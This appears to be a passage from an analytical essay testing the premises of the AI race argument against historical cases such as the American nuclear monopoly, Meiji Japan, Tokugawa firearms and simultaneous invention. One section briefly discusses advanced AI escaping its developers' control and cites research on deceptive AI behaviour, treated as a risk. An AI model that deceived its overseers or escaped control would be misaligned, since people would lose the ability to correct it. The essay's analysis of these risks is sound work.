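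The American lead in AI has not compounded so far. Futurism, citing Stanford University's 2026 report on AI, notes that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. American private investment in AI in 2025 was about twenty times China's. These figures show that being ahead and spending more is not enough to widen a lead. But they are weak evidence against Brose, because a small gap in the rankings can correspond to a large gap in practical ability, and because the argument is about AI that does most of the research itself.

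Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the most detailed version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31.

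He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power, since better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. If progress were fast enough, a lead of only months might suffice, perhaps through hacking alone.

The Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than it seems to. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. When American forces overthrew him in 2003, they beat his army within weeks and then spent years failing to pacify the country. Technological superiority won both wars but did not give the winner control of Iraqi society. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would also take over policing and surveillance, and he expects a dictator to use it that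 way at home. But the Gulf War would not support that argument, because the coalition had no comparable technology.

Amodei proposed a gentler plan, the "entente" strategy, that October in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than fighting. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies holding the upper hand as they did when the Soviet Union collapsed. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes this as perhaps "securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". Amodei has since put more emphasis on restraint.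 The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in January 2026 he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

The plan depends on the adversary waiting while its position gets worse. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States neared an overwhelming advantage. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year would have an obvious reason to act before then.

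A lead can also be valuable even if it doesn't last. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, said on a podcast that being first with AI for hacking and cyberdefence gives an advantage that is "significant but perishable" (ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*). The first country to have such AI can repair its own software before anyone attacks it. It can also plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's systems, which might keep working after the opponent's AI has caught up. A lead of a few months seems more likely to bring advantages like these than world domination, and they are reason enough for a defence ministry to hurry.

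### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had the kind of lead these arguments describe. It tested the first atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon yet made, in July 1945, and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement. Over the next four years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its control over Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that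 the American monopoly on the bomb probably made Stalin more careful to avoid war but more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look intimidated.

The bomb gave the United States so little control partly because the country had few of them. According to later government figures, it had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They judged that the attack would destroy perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe.

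American leaders were also unwilling to use their advantage, though some people wanted them to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to make itself the only nuclear power permanently if it had built up its arsenal and been ready to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme. The case shows that a government can hold a frightening lead for years without finding an acceptable way to make other countries obey, but it does not prove that such a lead could never bring domination.

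The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1949, before it learned of the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped the Soviet Union catch up, and its first bomb was nearly a copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

The atomic monopoly tests whether a leader can convert superior technology into power over others, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that conversion as much as on AI self-improvement. Believers in an unrecoverable lead can rightly object that the monopoly does not test whether an AI lead would grow, since atomic bombs do not design better atomic bombs.

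### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Unlike a bomb, electricity has thousands of uses. Economists call such technologies general-purpose technologies because the whole economy uses them and their benefits come as they spread. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) argues that these technologies change the balance between great powers in a way that depends little on who invents them.

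Ding argues against what he calls the leading-sector account, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries and collecting monopoly profits before others catch up, so its advantage is greatest early on. Ding thinks the largest gains come late and go to the country that uses the technology in the most industries. The first electric generator practical for industry appeared in the 1870s, but electricity took about another fifty years to noticeably raise overall productivity. Factories needed new machines and layouts, and above all people who knew how to use electric power. Ding therefore considers engineering schools and technical associations more important than star inventors and research laboratories.

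Ding compares the two accounts in three industrial revolutions. In the first, between 1780 and 1840, Britain became the leading economy. The usual story credits cotton textiles, but Ding credits Britain's large supply of people with the mechanical skills to install, repair and adapt machinery in many trades. French firms could get the machines but lacked enough such people to make full use of them.

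Germany dominated the new chemical industry between 1870 and 1914 because of its scientific research, but the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to the widespread adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American colleges supported by training many mechanical engineers.

From 1960 to 2000, Japan won large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but it never did. American firms and offices adopted computers more widely, with help from the rapid growth of computer science as a university subject. Ding and Dafoe (2023) calculate in *Engines of power* that even from 2000 to 2005, the American rate of computer use was nearly double Japan's.

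Three cases are too few to be conclusive, and historians can disagree about which technology mattered most in each. But Ding's findings are harder to dismiss because he chose periods that scholars had often used to support the leading-sector account. His theory explains economic leadership rather than control over society, and a country can have the world's most productive economy without controlling other societies.

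Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to armed forces. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, yet it could not take full advantage of electricity because Russia had little electrical industry. It did keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies can entrench armed forces that have strong civilian industries behind them. This is a kind of lasting power, so their work does not refute premise 2, but it suggests that a country would have to lead in the civilian industries that support a technology.

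Several writers apply this reasoning to the contest with China. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) estimates that China is three to seven months behind, and calls such a gap militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that China treats AI as a general-purpose technology to spread across its economy. If Ding is right, that is a better route to power than having the best model. It could still lead to a race to train engineers and rebuild workplaces, but neither requires anyone to rush out an untested model.

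AI that automates research might be an exception to this pattern. In Ding's cases the scarce resource was skilled people, and this kind of AI would itself supply skill. It could write the software that connects it to a factory's machines, and teach the staff. In AI research, the technology hardly needs to spread at all, because its developer is also its first user. A developer could get the full benefit there while the rest of the economy was still adopting the technology.

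Outside the laboratory, many of the old delays would remain. Builders would still need time to put up power stations, doctors would have to test drugs on patients, and generals would have to trust a system before giving it weapons. So Ding's theory would probably still describe how AI makes a country rich and well armed, though at a faster pace. The theory would fail if a leader could win with software alone. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that hacking alone could shut down a rival's armed forces is therefore important. Nobody has shown that it could, and a military that expected the attack could keep its most important weapons off any network.

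### A lead in something nobody controls

Developers of advanced AI know much less about what their systems will do than Robert Moses knew about the effects of a low bridge. If they cannot make an AI system act as they intend, its power will belong to the system itself or to nobody, however far ahead the developers are.

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's case against falling behind. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but also treats an American lead as protection for the United States. Bauschard asks why we should assume that Americans will still be in charge of AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be racing towards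 its own defeat. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, notes that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI has since weakened the grounds for his optimism.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei answer that careful work makes control more likely, though not certain, and that a comfortable lead gives time for that work. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead by two years instead of two months, so that it could spend six months of the lead on safety at a critical moment. Amodei's 2026 call for pacing relies on the same idea. This is a good answer if the leader really does slow down, but a government that has spent years insisting that every month counts may find that hard.

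Racing to build superintelligence can reduce a country's chance of gaining power from it. Suppose that a careful country has a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of controlling it. Its chance of doing both is 30 per cent. If racing raises the chance of being first to 70 per cent but cuts the chance of control to 40 per cent, the chance of doing both falls to 28 per cent, and the country is more likely to build something it cannot control. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to race for power needs to estimate both the chance of being first and the chance of control.

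If China's developers could not control a superintelligence either, building one first would not let Beijing rule the world. The United States would then have more reason to fear a Chinese accident than Chinese domination, and good reason to hope that China's safety researchers succeed.

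## Do societies that refuse a technology fall behind?

A lead in AI may bring less control than its advocates hope, but a country can still fear going without AI. This fear is the subject of Premise 3 of the racing argument, which holds that those who refuse a powerful technology, or slow it down, fall behind and lose the power to choose.

The usual reason for thinking that societies fall behind when they refuse a technology is selection by competition, in which military and economic rivalry favours societies that adopt powerful technologies. Some societies have a technology that makes them richer or better at war. They conquer their neighbours, or outgrow them until the neighbours have to accept their terms. Other societies see this happening and copy the technology in time. Eventually, nearly every surviving society uses it, even if hardly anyone wanted it.

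Competition between societies resembles natural selection, except that a society can copy its rivals. A king who fears a neighbour's cannon can buy his own, so a technology can spread through fear alone, without conquest. But rulers first have to notice the threat, work out what makes the rival strong, and persuade people at home to pay for the change.

### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) illustrated this idea by imagining a group of tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can live in peace. But suppose one tribe wants to expand and has found a way to make itself stronger.

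A threatened tribe may then meet one of four fates. The aggressor may destroy it and take its land. The aggressor may conquer the tribe and remake it to serve the conqueror. The tribe may flee to a poor, inaccessible place and leave its land to the growing empire. Or it may defend itself successfully, but only by adopting whatever made the aggressor strong, and so becoming more like the aggressor. In all four cases, what Schmookler calls "the ways of power" spread. He says that "no one is free to choose peace" because one ambitious tribe is enough to start the process.

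He blames this on anarchy, the absence of any authority over the tribes, more than on human nature. He also doesn't claim that people care mainly about power. When coal dust blackened the English countryside, birds ate the pale moths and the dark ones multiplied, but being dark did not become their purpose in life. Similarly, people may spend their days farming, praying and raising children while competition slowly removes the societies that cannot defend themselves.

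Schmookler's theory concerns the very long run, and he accepts that weaker ways of life can last for generations or even centuries beside stronger ones. One of his examples of a powerful state eventually absorbing a weak neighbour was the Soviet Union's annexation of Lithuania, but within seven years of the book's publication, Lithuania was independent again and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Over ten thousand years, societies have become larger, more complex and more centralised, as his theory predicts. But he points out that these changes also help societies do things unrelated to competition, so the trend alone cannot show that selection caused them. People may have wanted irrigation, for example, because they were hungry.

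The parable leaves out some possible outcomes, such as the peaceful tribes joining forces against the aggressor, or one of them being protected by a mountain range or a strong ally. Schmookler also counts organisation, ideology and psychology as sources of power, along with technology, so a tribe might hold off a better-armed enemy because its people were more united. The parable therefore supports the claim that societies need enough power to survive, which is weaker than the claim that they need every powerful technology.

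The theory supports the third premise of advocates of racing, but it is uncomfortable for them. They want to build AI first to protect their way of life, but in the parable, the tribe that arms itself gives up much of its old way of life to survive. If competition is that strict, the strongest society has no more freedom than the others, because it too must keep doing whatever keeps it strong.

Dafoe's "military-economic adaptationism," which he named in 2015, is a more careful version of the parable. It holds that competition between societies removes many of the results of people's choices. He presented it as a special case of a wider theory in which other pressures, including people's tastes and values, also help determine which arrangements spread.

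Dafoe expects the theory to hold only when competition is intense and the technology makes a large difference to military or economic strength. Where competition is weak, people can choose something less efficient that they like better. The process also needs a long time to work, so the theory may be of little use for judging what is lost by delaying an AI model by twelve months.

### Two centuries of adoption

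If competition drives the spread of technology, technology should spread faster when competition is stronger. The political scientists Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years.

They reasoned that governments usually face pressure to block new technologies, because established firms and workers stand to lose from them. A foreign threat gives a government a reason to resist that pressure. In their mathematical model, the weaker state in a dispute backs down when the two sides are very unequal, but closely matched states both escalate because each has a fair chance of winning. So the more evenly power is spread among states, the more often a government faces a contest that better technology could help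 it win.

To measure how evenly power is spread, Milner and Solstad used a standard index. It takes each state's average share of the world total for six resources: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If πᵢ is the share of state i and n is the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The index is 0 when all states have equal resources and 1 when a single state has them all. In a world of ten states, for example, it would be 0.5 if one state had 55 per cent of the resources and the other nine had 5 per cent each.

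They measured technology by counting units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of railway, and calculating how fast the count grew each year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country replacing telegrams with telephones would not look backward.

Technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. Use of a new technology grew by 4.26 per cent a year on average. When the concentration index was one standard deviation lower (0.24 instead of 0.28), growth was 5.6 per cent, or about 31 per cent faster. This difference was larger than those associated with war, civil war or a change in how democratic a country was. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

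Milner and Solstad also looked at how Sweden decided to fund railways. For more than 25 years, its parliament had refused to pay for them. Large landowners disliked railways, and some opponents said they would spread cholera. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France later joined. Nobody had attacked Sweden, and its politicians already knew that trains could move troops, but they now felt less safe. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon approved the money, and by the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

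The statistical result has limits, some of which the two researchers point out. Predicting one thing from another does not prove that the first caused the second. Iron production and energy use depend on technology, so the index partly measures what it is supposed to explain, although the result held when the researchers left those two resources out. Fear may also not be the only mechanism. When many states are powerful, they find it harder to agree to keep a technology from others, so buyers may find more sellers. The study covers 188 years, but the distribution of power changes slowly, so those years contain only a handful of separate rises and falls.

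The study has a larger gap as a test of premise 3, because it does not track what happened to countries that held back. It shows that governments adopt technology faster when they have more reason to feel threatened, but not whether they were right to believe that refusal would ruin them. Sweden, for example, built railways and stayed out of the war, which doesn't show what would have happened to it without railways.

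The study is also about adopting technologies rather than inventing them. Milner and Solstad cite estimates that in most countries, about 90 per cent or more of the productivity growth from technology comes from foreign sources. For the twenty technologies, they found no link between the distribution of power and the pace of invention. Nearly every country that prospered in these two centuries relied mostly on inventions from elsewhere, so a country can avoid falling behind without being the first to invent a technology.

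### Stalin's ten years

Governments have used the fear of falling behind to justify terrible things. In February 1931 Joseph Stalin spoke to Soviet industrial managers, some of whom hoped for a slower pace. He told them that their country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to close the gap in ten. "Either we do it, or we shall go under," he said, in the translation that Milner and Solstad quote. He listed the foreign powers that he said had beaten Russia because it was backward.

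Germany invaded ten years and four months later. The Soviet Union survived, partly because its new factories built more tanks than Germany's did. Few cases support premise 3 better. Had it stayed agricultural, the Soviet Union would probably have lost, and the Nazi government intended to starve and enslave much of its population.

But Stalin was defending a particular pace and method. To feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery, the state forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. Economic historians still disagree about how much of the later industrial strength depended on this policy, and some think a gentler one would have produced as much. A real threat doesn't justify everything a government does in the name of meeting it, but Stalin claimed in his speech that asking for a slower pace meant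 asking for defeat.

### China and Japan

In the nineteenth century, China and Japan both faced Western states with better ships and guns. By 1905 Japan had defeated both China and Russia, and China's ruling dynasty, the Qing, fell six years later. China had seemed better placed to respond. It had far more people and wealth, and a central bureaucracy that had run the country for centuries, while Japan was divided into about 260 domains, most of them under lords with their own soldiers. China also had more to fear, with the Russian, British and French empires on its land borders, while the sea protected Japan.

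Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, attribute the difference between China and Japan to each country's past. China had dominated East Asia for centuries, so its officials had good reason to think its institutions worked. Japan had long been weaker than China, and its leaders were more willing to believe they had to change. Haym and Motin call the hold of old practices "embeddedness" and think it affected both how soon leaders saw a need for reform and whether the officials and local notables who had to carry out the reforms would support them.

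In Japan both groups moved fairly quickly. American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to demand that the country open its ports. In 1863 and 1864 Western ships bombarded Satsuma and Chōshū, the two domains whose samurai would lead the reform. These samurai overthrew the government in 1868 in the name of the emperor, in what is called the Meiji Restoration. Over the next ten years they abolished the domains, created a national land tax, and replaced the samurai with a conscript army. Many of the reformers had started out under the slogan of driving out the barbarians, but by 1887 one of them, Inoue Kaoru, wanted "a new, European-style empire on the edge of Asia".

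China lost a war to Britain in 1842 and another to Britain and France in 1860. In the 1860s many of its leaders still thought it could beat the Europeans if it really tried. Some officials bought modern weapons and built arsenals, but the court did not make this national policy or reorganise the army, and it did not allow railway development until 1889. In 1898 the young emperor announced sweeping reforms, but conservatives ended them with a coup that September. By the time the court committed itself to reform in 1901, it had lost much of its control over the provinces, where local notables had raised their own armies to put down the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864. In 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, which had been one of its last means of keeping those notables loyal.

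This is good evidence that being able to adopt a technology is not enough, and that people also have to believe they need it and agree to pay for it. It is less clear that embeddedness explains those beliefs. Haym and Motin detect embeddedness partly by looking for resistance to reform, which is also what they want it to explain. They admit that they can hardly separate leaders' beliefs from elite unity. China also had problems that Japan did not. The Taiping Rebellion killed perhaps 20 million people, and many Chinese regarded the Qing, who were Manchus, as foreigners, so the court might have failed even if it had seen the danger in 1842.

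The comparison partly supports premise 3. China did fall behind, and it lost territory, money and control of its own tariffs. But it had not refused Western weapons. In 1894 its northern fleet included two German-built battleships that were larger than any ship Japan had, and Japan's navy still beat it. China had bought the weapons without building the tax system, training and command that made them useful. A country that rushes to acquire the most advanced AI models could make a similar mistake.

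Japan's case suggests that a country can start late and still catch up. Japan began industrialising several decades after Britain, and was a great power within about forty years of the Restoration. Its history also fits the parable, because it escaped conquest by becoming more like the countries that threatened it, and then threatened its own neighbours. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

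### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

An earlier case, Japan, became the most famous example of a society that gave up a powerful weapon. Portuguese guns reached Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews, they turned away from guns after 1637 and did without them for more than 200 years, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived.

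In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin called Japan's experience a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but doubted some of the lessons Perrin drew from it. He could not see how it proved, as Perrin claimed, that a country could be prosperous and civilised without economic growth.

Japanese historians have since rejected the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their work, most of which English-speaking writers had ignored. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their swords, guns and other weapons, but his officials mostly sought swords, because he wanted to distinguish warriors, who could carry two swords in public, from everybody else. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer.

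Surviving counts leave little doubt that villagers in Tokugawa Japan kept guns. In part of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 they had 586. Some historians writing in English also dispute Perrin's account, including Howell (2009) in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*.

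The use of guns against people did decline. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, punished private violence severely. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers. Villagers who rose up to demand lower taxes might fire guns as a signal, but they and their lord's men did not shoot at each other. A lord who broke this rule risked losing his standing with the people he governed.

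The shogunate also required gunsmiths to get its permission to sell, and production fell steeply in the later seventeenth century. Most of the remaining guns were old-style matchlocks, while European armies replaced theirs with flintlocks and then rifles. Japan kept the gun but stopped trying to improve it, so it is still an example of a society that let a military technology stagnate for two centuries.

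Japan could keep its old guns because the shogunate had already defeated its rivals at home, and nobody abroad was both able and eager to invade. Military competition had more or less stopped. When it resumed in 1853, Japan's weapons were badly out of date and the country had to accept unequal treaties. Keeping the old guns had done very little visible harm by 1800, but a lot by 1860.

Even if Perrin had been right about the guns, his lesson would not carry over to nuclear weapons. One government ruled all of Japan and could inspect the workshops and punish those who disobeyed. No government has that authority over the nuclear powers or the countries building AI. The case is more useful as evidence about how long a society can wait and still catch up, since Japan had fallen two hundred years behind in firearms and caught up within a generation.

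### How Europeans built their empires

Most people who say that backward societies lose have European expansion in mind. Kinkel (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, sums up the usual explanation, which historians call the military revolution. Between 1450 and 1750, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to raise larger, better-trained armies and build bureaucracies to manage them. Constant war weeded out the rulers who failed. On this view, Europeans conquered other continents with what they had learned from fighting each other.

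In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Sharman (2018) argues that Europeans did not fight overseas with the large, drilled armies that defined the military revolution. They sent small expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas, which did well when they found local allies and avoided offending strong local rulers. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon.

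Even in the Americas, where Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca Empire with about 170 men, the Spanish owed their victories to European diseases and alliances with local peoples, according to the argument recounted in the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. The review contrasts this with the view of the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who thinks that centuries of rivalry gave Europeans better gunpowder weapons, above all on their ships. The two views are partly compatible, because European ships were usually better but could not take an inland capital, and the rulers of large Asian states cared more about land than sea.

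Sharman developed the argument in his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019). According to the publisher's description on the London Review Bookshop's page, the book challenges the belief that "Darwinian military competition" gave Europeans a decisive advantage. He thinks selection among states is too weak and slow to have the effects people attribute to it. It would need to eliminate inefficient states often, but most badly run states survive for a very long time. Learning from war is also hard because great wars are rare and each has many causes. A ruler who wins may never know whether he did so because of his cannon, his allies or the weather.

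If Sharman is right, we would not expect rulers to copy their rivals reliably, and often they did not. In earlier work with Andrew Phillips, he pointed out that the Mughals did not copy the Europeans on India's coast. Haym and Motin reply that the Mughals had no reason to. Europeans held a few small trading posts there, and did not conquer much of the interior until the second half of the eighteenth century. A sensible Indian ruler would have studied his large neighbours instead. This is a fair answer, but it also implies that a society may not recognise the rival that matters until late.

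The case for selection is much stronger after about 1800. European armies had steamships, railways and eventually machine guns, and at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50 of its own. Sharman does not deny the gap in weapons, but the Asian Review of Books' review of his *Empires of the Weak* quotes him as saying that the empires of this period were often "prestige projects" that added little to European power, and that "Europeans didn't win in the end". Most of the colonies were independent by the 1970s, and the United States has lost several wars to poorer opponents since then.

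That answer is weaker than it may seem. The colonised peoples who regained their independence had first lived under foreign rule for generations, which is the outcome premise 3 describes. Those who won independence by fighting usually used modern weapons. The Vietnamese communists had Soviet missiles and Chinese rifles, and Ethiopia had bought rifles from several European countries before it defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. They had adopted the technology without leading in it, and they defeated countries that did lead.

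Conquest has also become much rarer. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that very few states have disappeared through violence since 1945, and attributed much of this to an international norm against conquest. The norm is under strain, and strong countries can still hurt weak ones through trade, sabotage or limited war. Even so, a government that falls behind today is less likely to lose its country than one that fell behind in 1850.

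### When refusal is costly

Refusing a technology is dangerous only if the technology gives a rival usable power, as machine guns did, at least against people who had none. Technologies that mostly bring comfort or prestige don't give that kind of power, and many others fall in between. The rival also has to be within reach and willing to attack. Japan's old guns did it little harm for two centuries because it had no such rival.

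A society that refuses a technology can also rely on others for protection. About 400,000 Amish people in North America do without cars and mains electricity, and their numbers are growing. They can live this way because a government with an army protects them. West Germany and Japan did without nuclear weapons after the Second World War, relied on American protection and became two of the richest countries in the world. But a protector may want something in return or change its mind, and a great power has nobody stronger to protect it. This is one reason premise 3 worries the United States and China more than it should worry Norway.

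Time matters as much as any of these. Holding back is fairly safe as long as a society can catch up in less time than passes between the first clear warning and the moment when a rival can do serious harm. Meiji Japan had its warning by 1853 and was strong enough by 1895. China had a warning at least ten years earlier, but could not agree to act on it. Catching up therefore depends greatly on what a society keeps while it waits. Japan had a literate warrior class that it could turn into officials, and people who wanted to learn.

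For AI, this means that premise 3 treats several separate choices as one. A country can use AI to defend its networks and still keep it out of its courts. A country that delays its most capable models for a year but keeps its chips, data centres and engineers also keeps c short, so it is in a far better position than one that never had them. The historical cases give little reason to think that such a delay would be ruinous. But they would be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself so quickly that w shrank to a few months, because in all of these cases the people who fell behind had years to notice.

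## Will the technology be built anyway?

A country that can safely wait for a technology may still see no point in waiting if somebody else will build it regardless. This is premise 4 of the racing argument, and people usually express it by calling the technology inevitable. Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel said in 1998, "Whatever can be done, will be done." Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to clone human beings, said the same year, "If I don't do it, someone else will." No credible report of a cloned human has appeared in the 28 years since. Karpf quotes both men in *the myth of technological inevitability*.

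People who call a technology inevitable often treat three claims as one. The arrival claim is that the technology will exist some day. The futility claim is that one actor's restraint will not change when or how it arrives. The permission claim is that the actor may therefore build it.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, a careful version of the arrival claim, holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture sets no date, and Bostrom still saw a point in steering technology. He proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if an engineered virus and its vaccine are both certain to arrive, it matters a great deal which arrives first.

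### Simultaneous invention

The fullest recent case for premise 4 is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

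People who argue that a technology will be built anyway base this partly on how inventors keep reaching the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

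The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had already listed 148 cases of multiple discovery.

These cases show that a single inventor often matters little. If Whittle had never worked on jet engines, there would still have been one in 1937. The cases show much less about whether a whole society could have chosen not to build a technology, because neither Britain nor Germany was trying to avoid jet engines. Both countries were rearming, and engineers in both could read much the same physics.

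Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out whatever nobody discovered. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand people reaching at random for a thousand ripe apples. On average, about 264 apples attract two or more hands, which looks like a strong tendency to converge, but about 368 attract none. Someone may still pick the missed apples next season, so the example doesn't refute the arrival claim, but it does show that multiple discoveries can be common even when people don't make every discovery as soon as it becomes possible.

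Penicillin is an example of a valuable technology that was developed slowly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She takes this delay as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people suppose.

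AI has moved much faster. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Price's comparison of discoveries to apples suggests a reason for this speed. If people reach for apples at random and there are five people for each apple, fewer than one apple in a hundred goes unpicked. AI research is now so crowded that if one laboratory has an idea, another will probably have it soon. But the field is crowded because investors and governments fund it, and they could reduce that funding.

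### Aztecs, Spaniards and the wheel

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around central squares, used currency, and had a monarch, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to evolution, which produced very similar eyes in vertebrates and in the octopus and its relatives.

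Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks the belief that a technology will be built anyway resembles John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a handcart, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Some inventions were also lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD.

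Drago may be too quick to dismiss geography. Inca roads climbed steep slopes on stone steps, where carts would have been useless. If that is why the Incas did not use carts, they were responding sensibly to local conditions, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. The lost Greek machine is better evidence for Drago, because people had once known how to build it and the heavens had not changed.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, defends the use of such old cases in *No True Scotland*. One of them is Cahokia, a Native American city near what is now St. Louis, which had a complex, hierarchical society but no writing. Maas warns that people can make convergence true by definition. If a society counts as a technological civilisation only when it has writing, roads and stone monuments, then all technological civilisations will have them.

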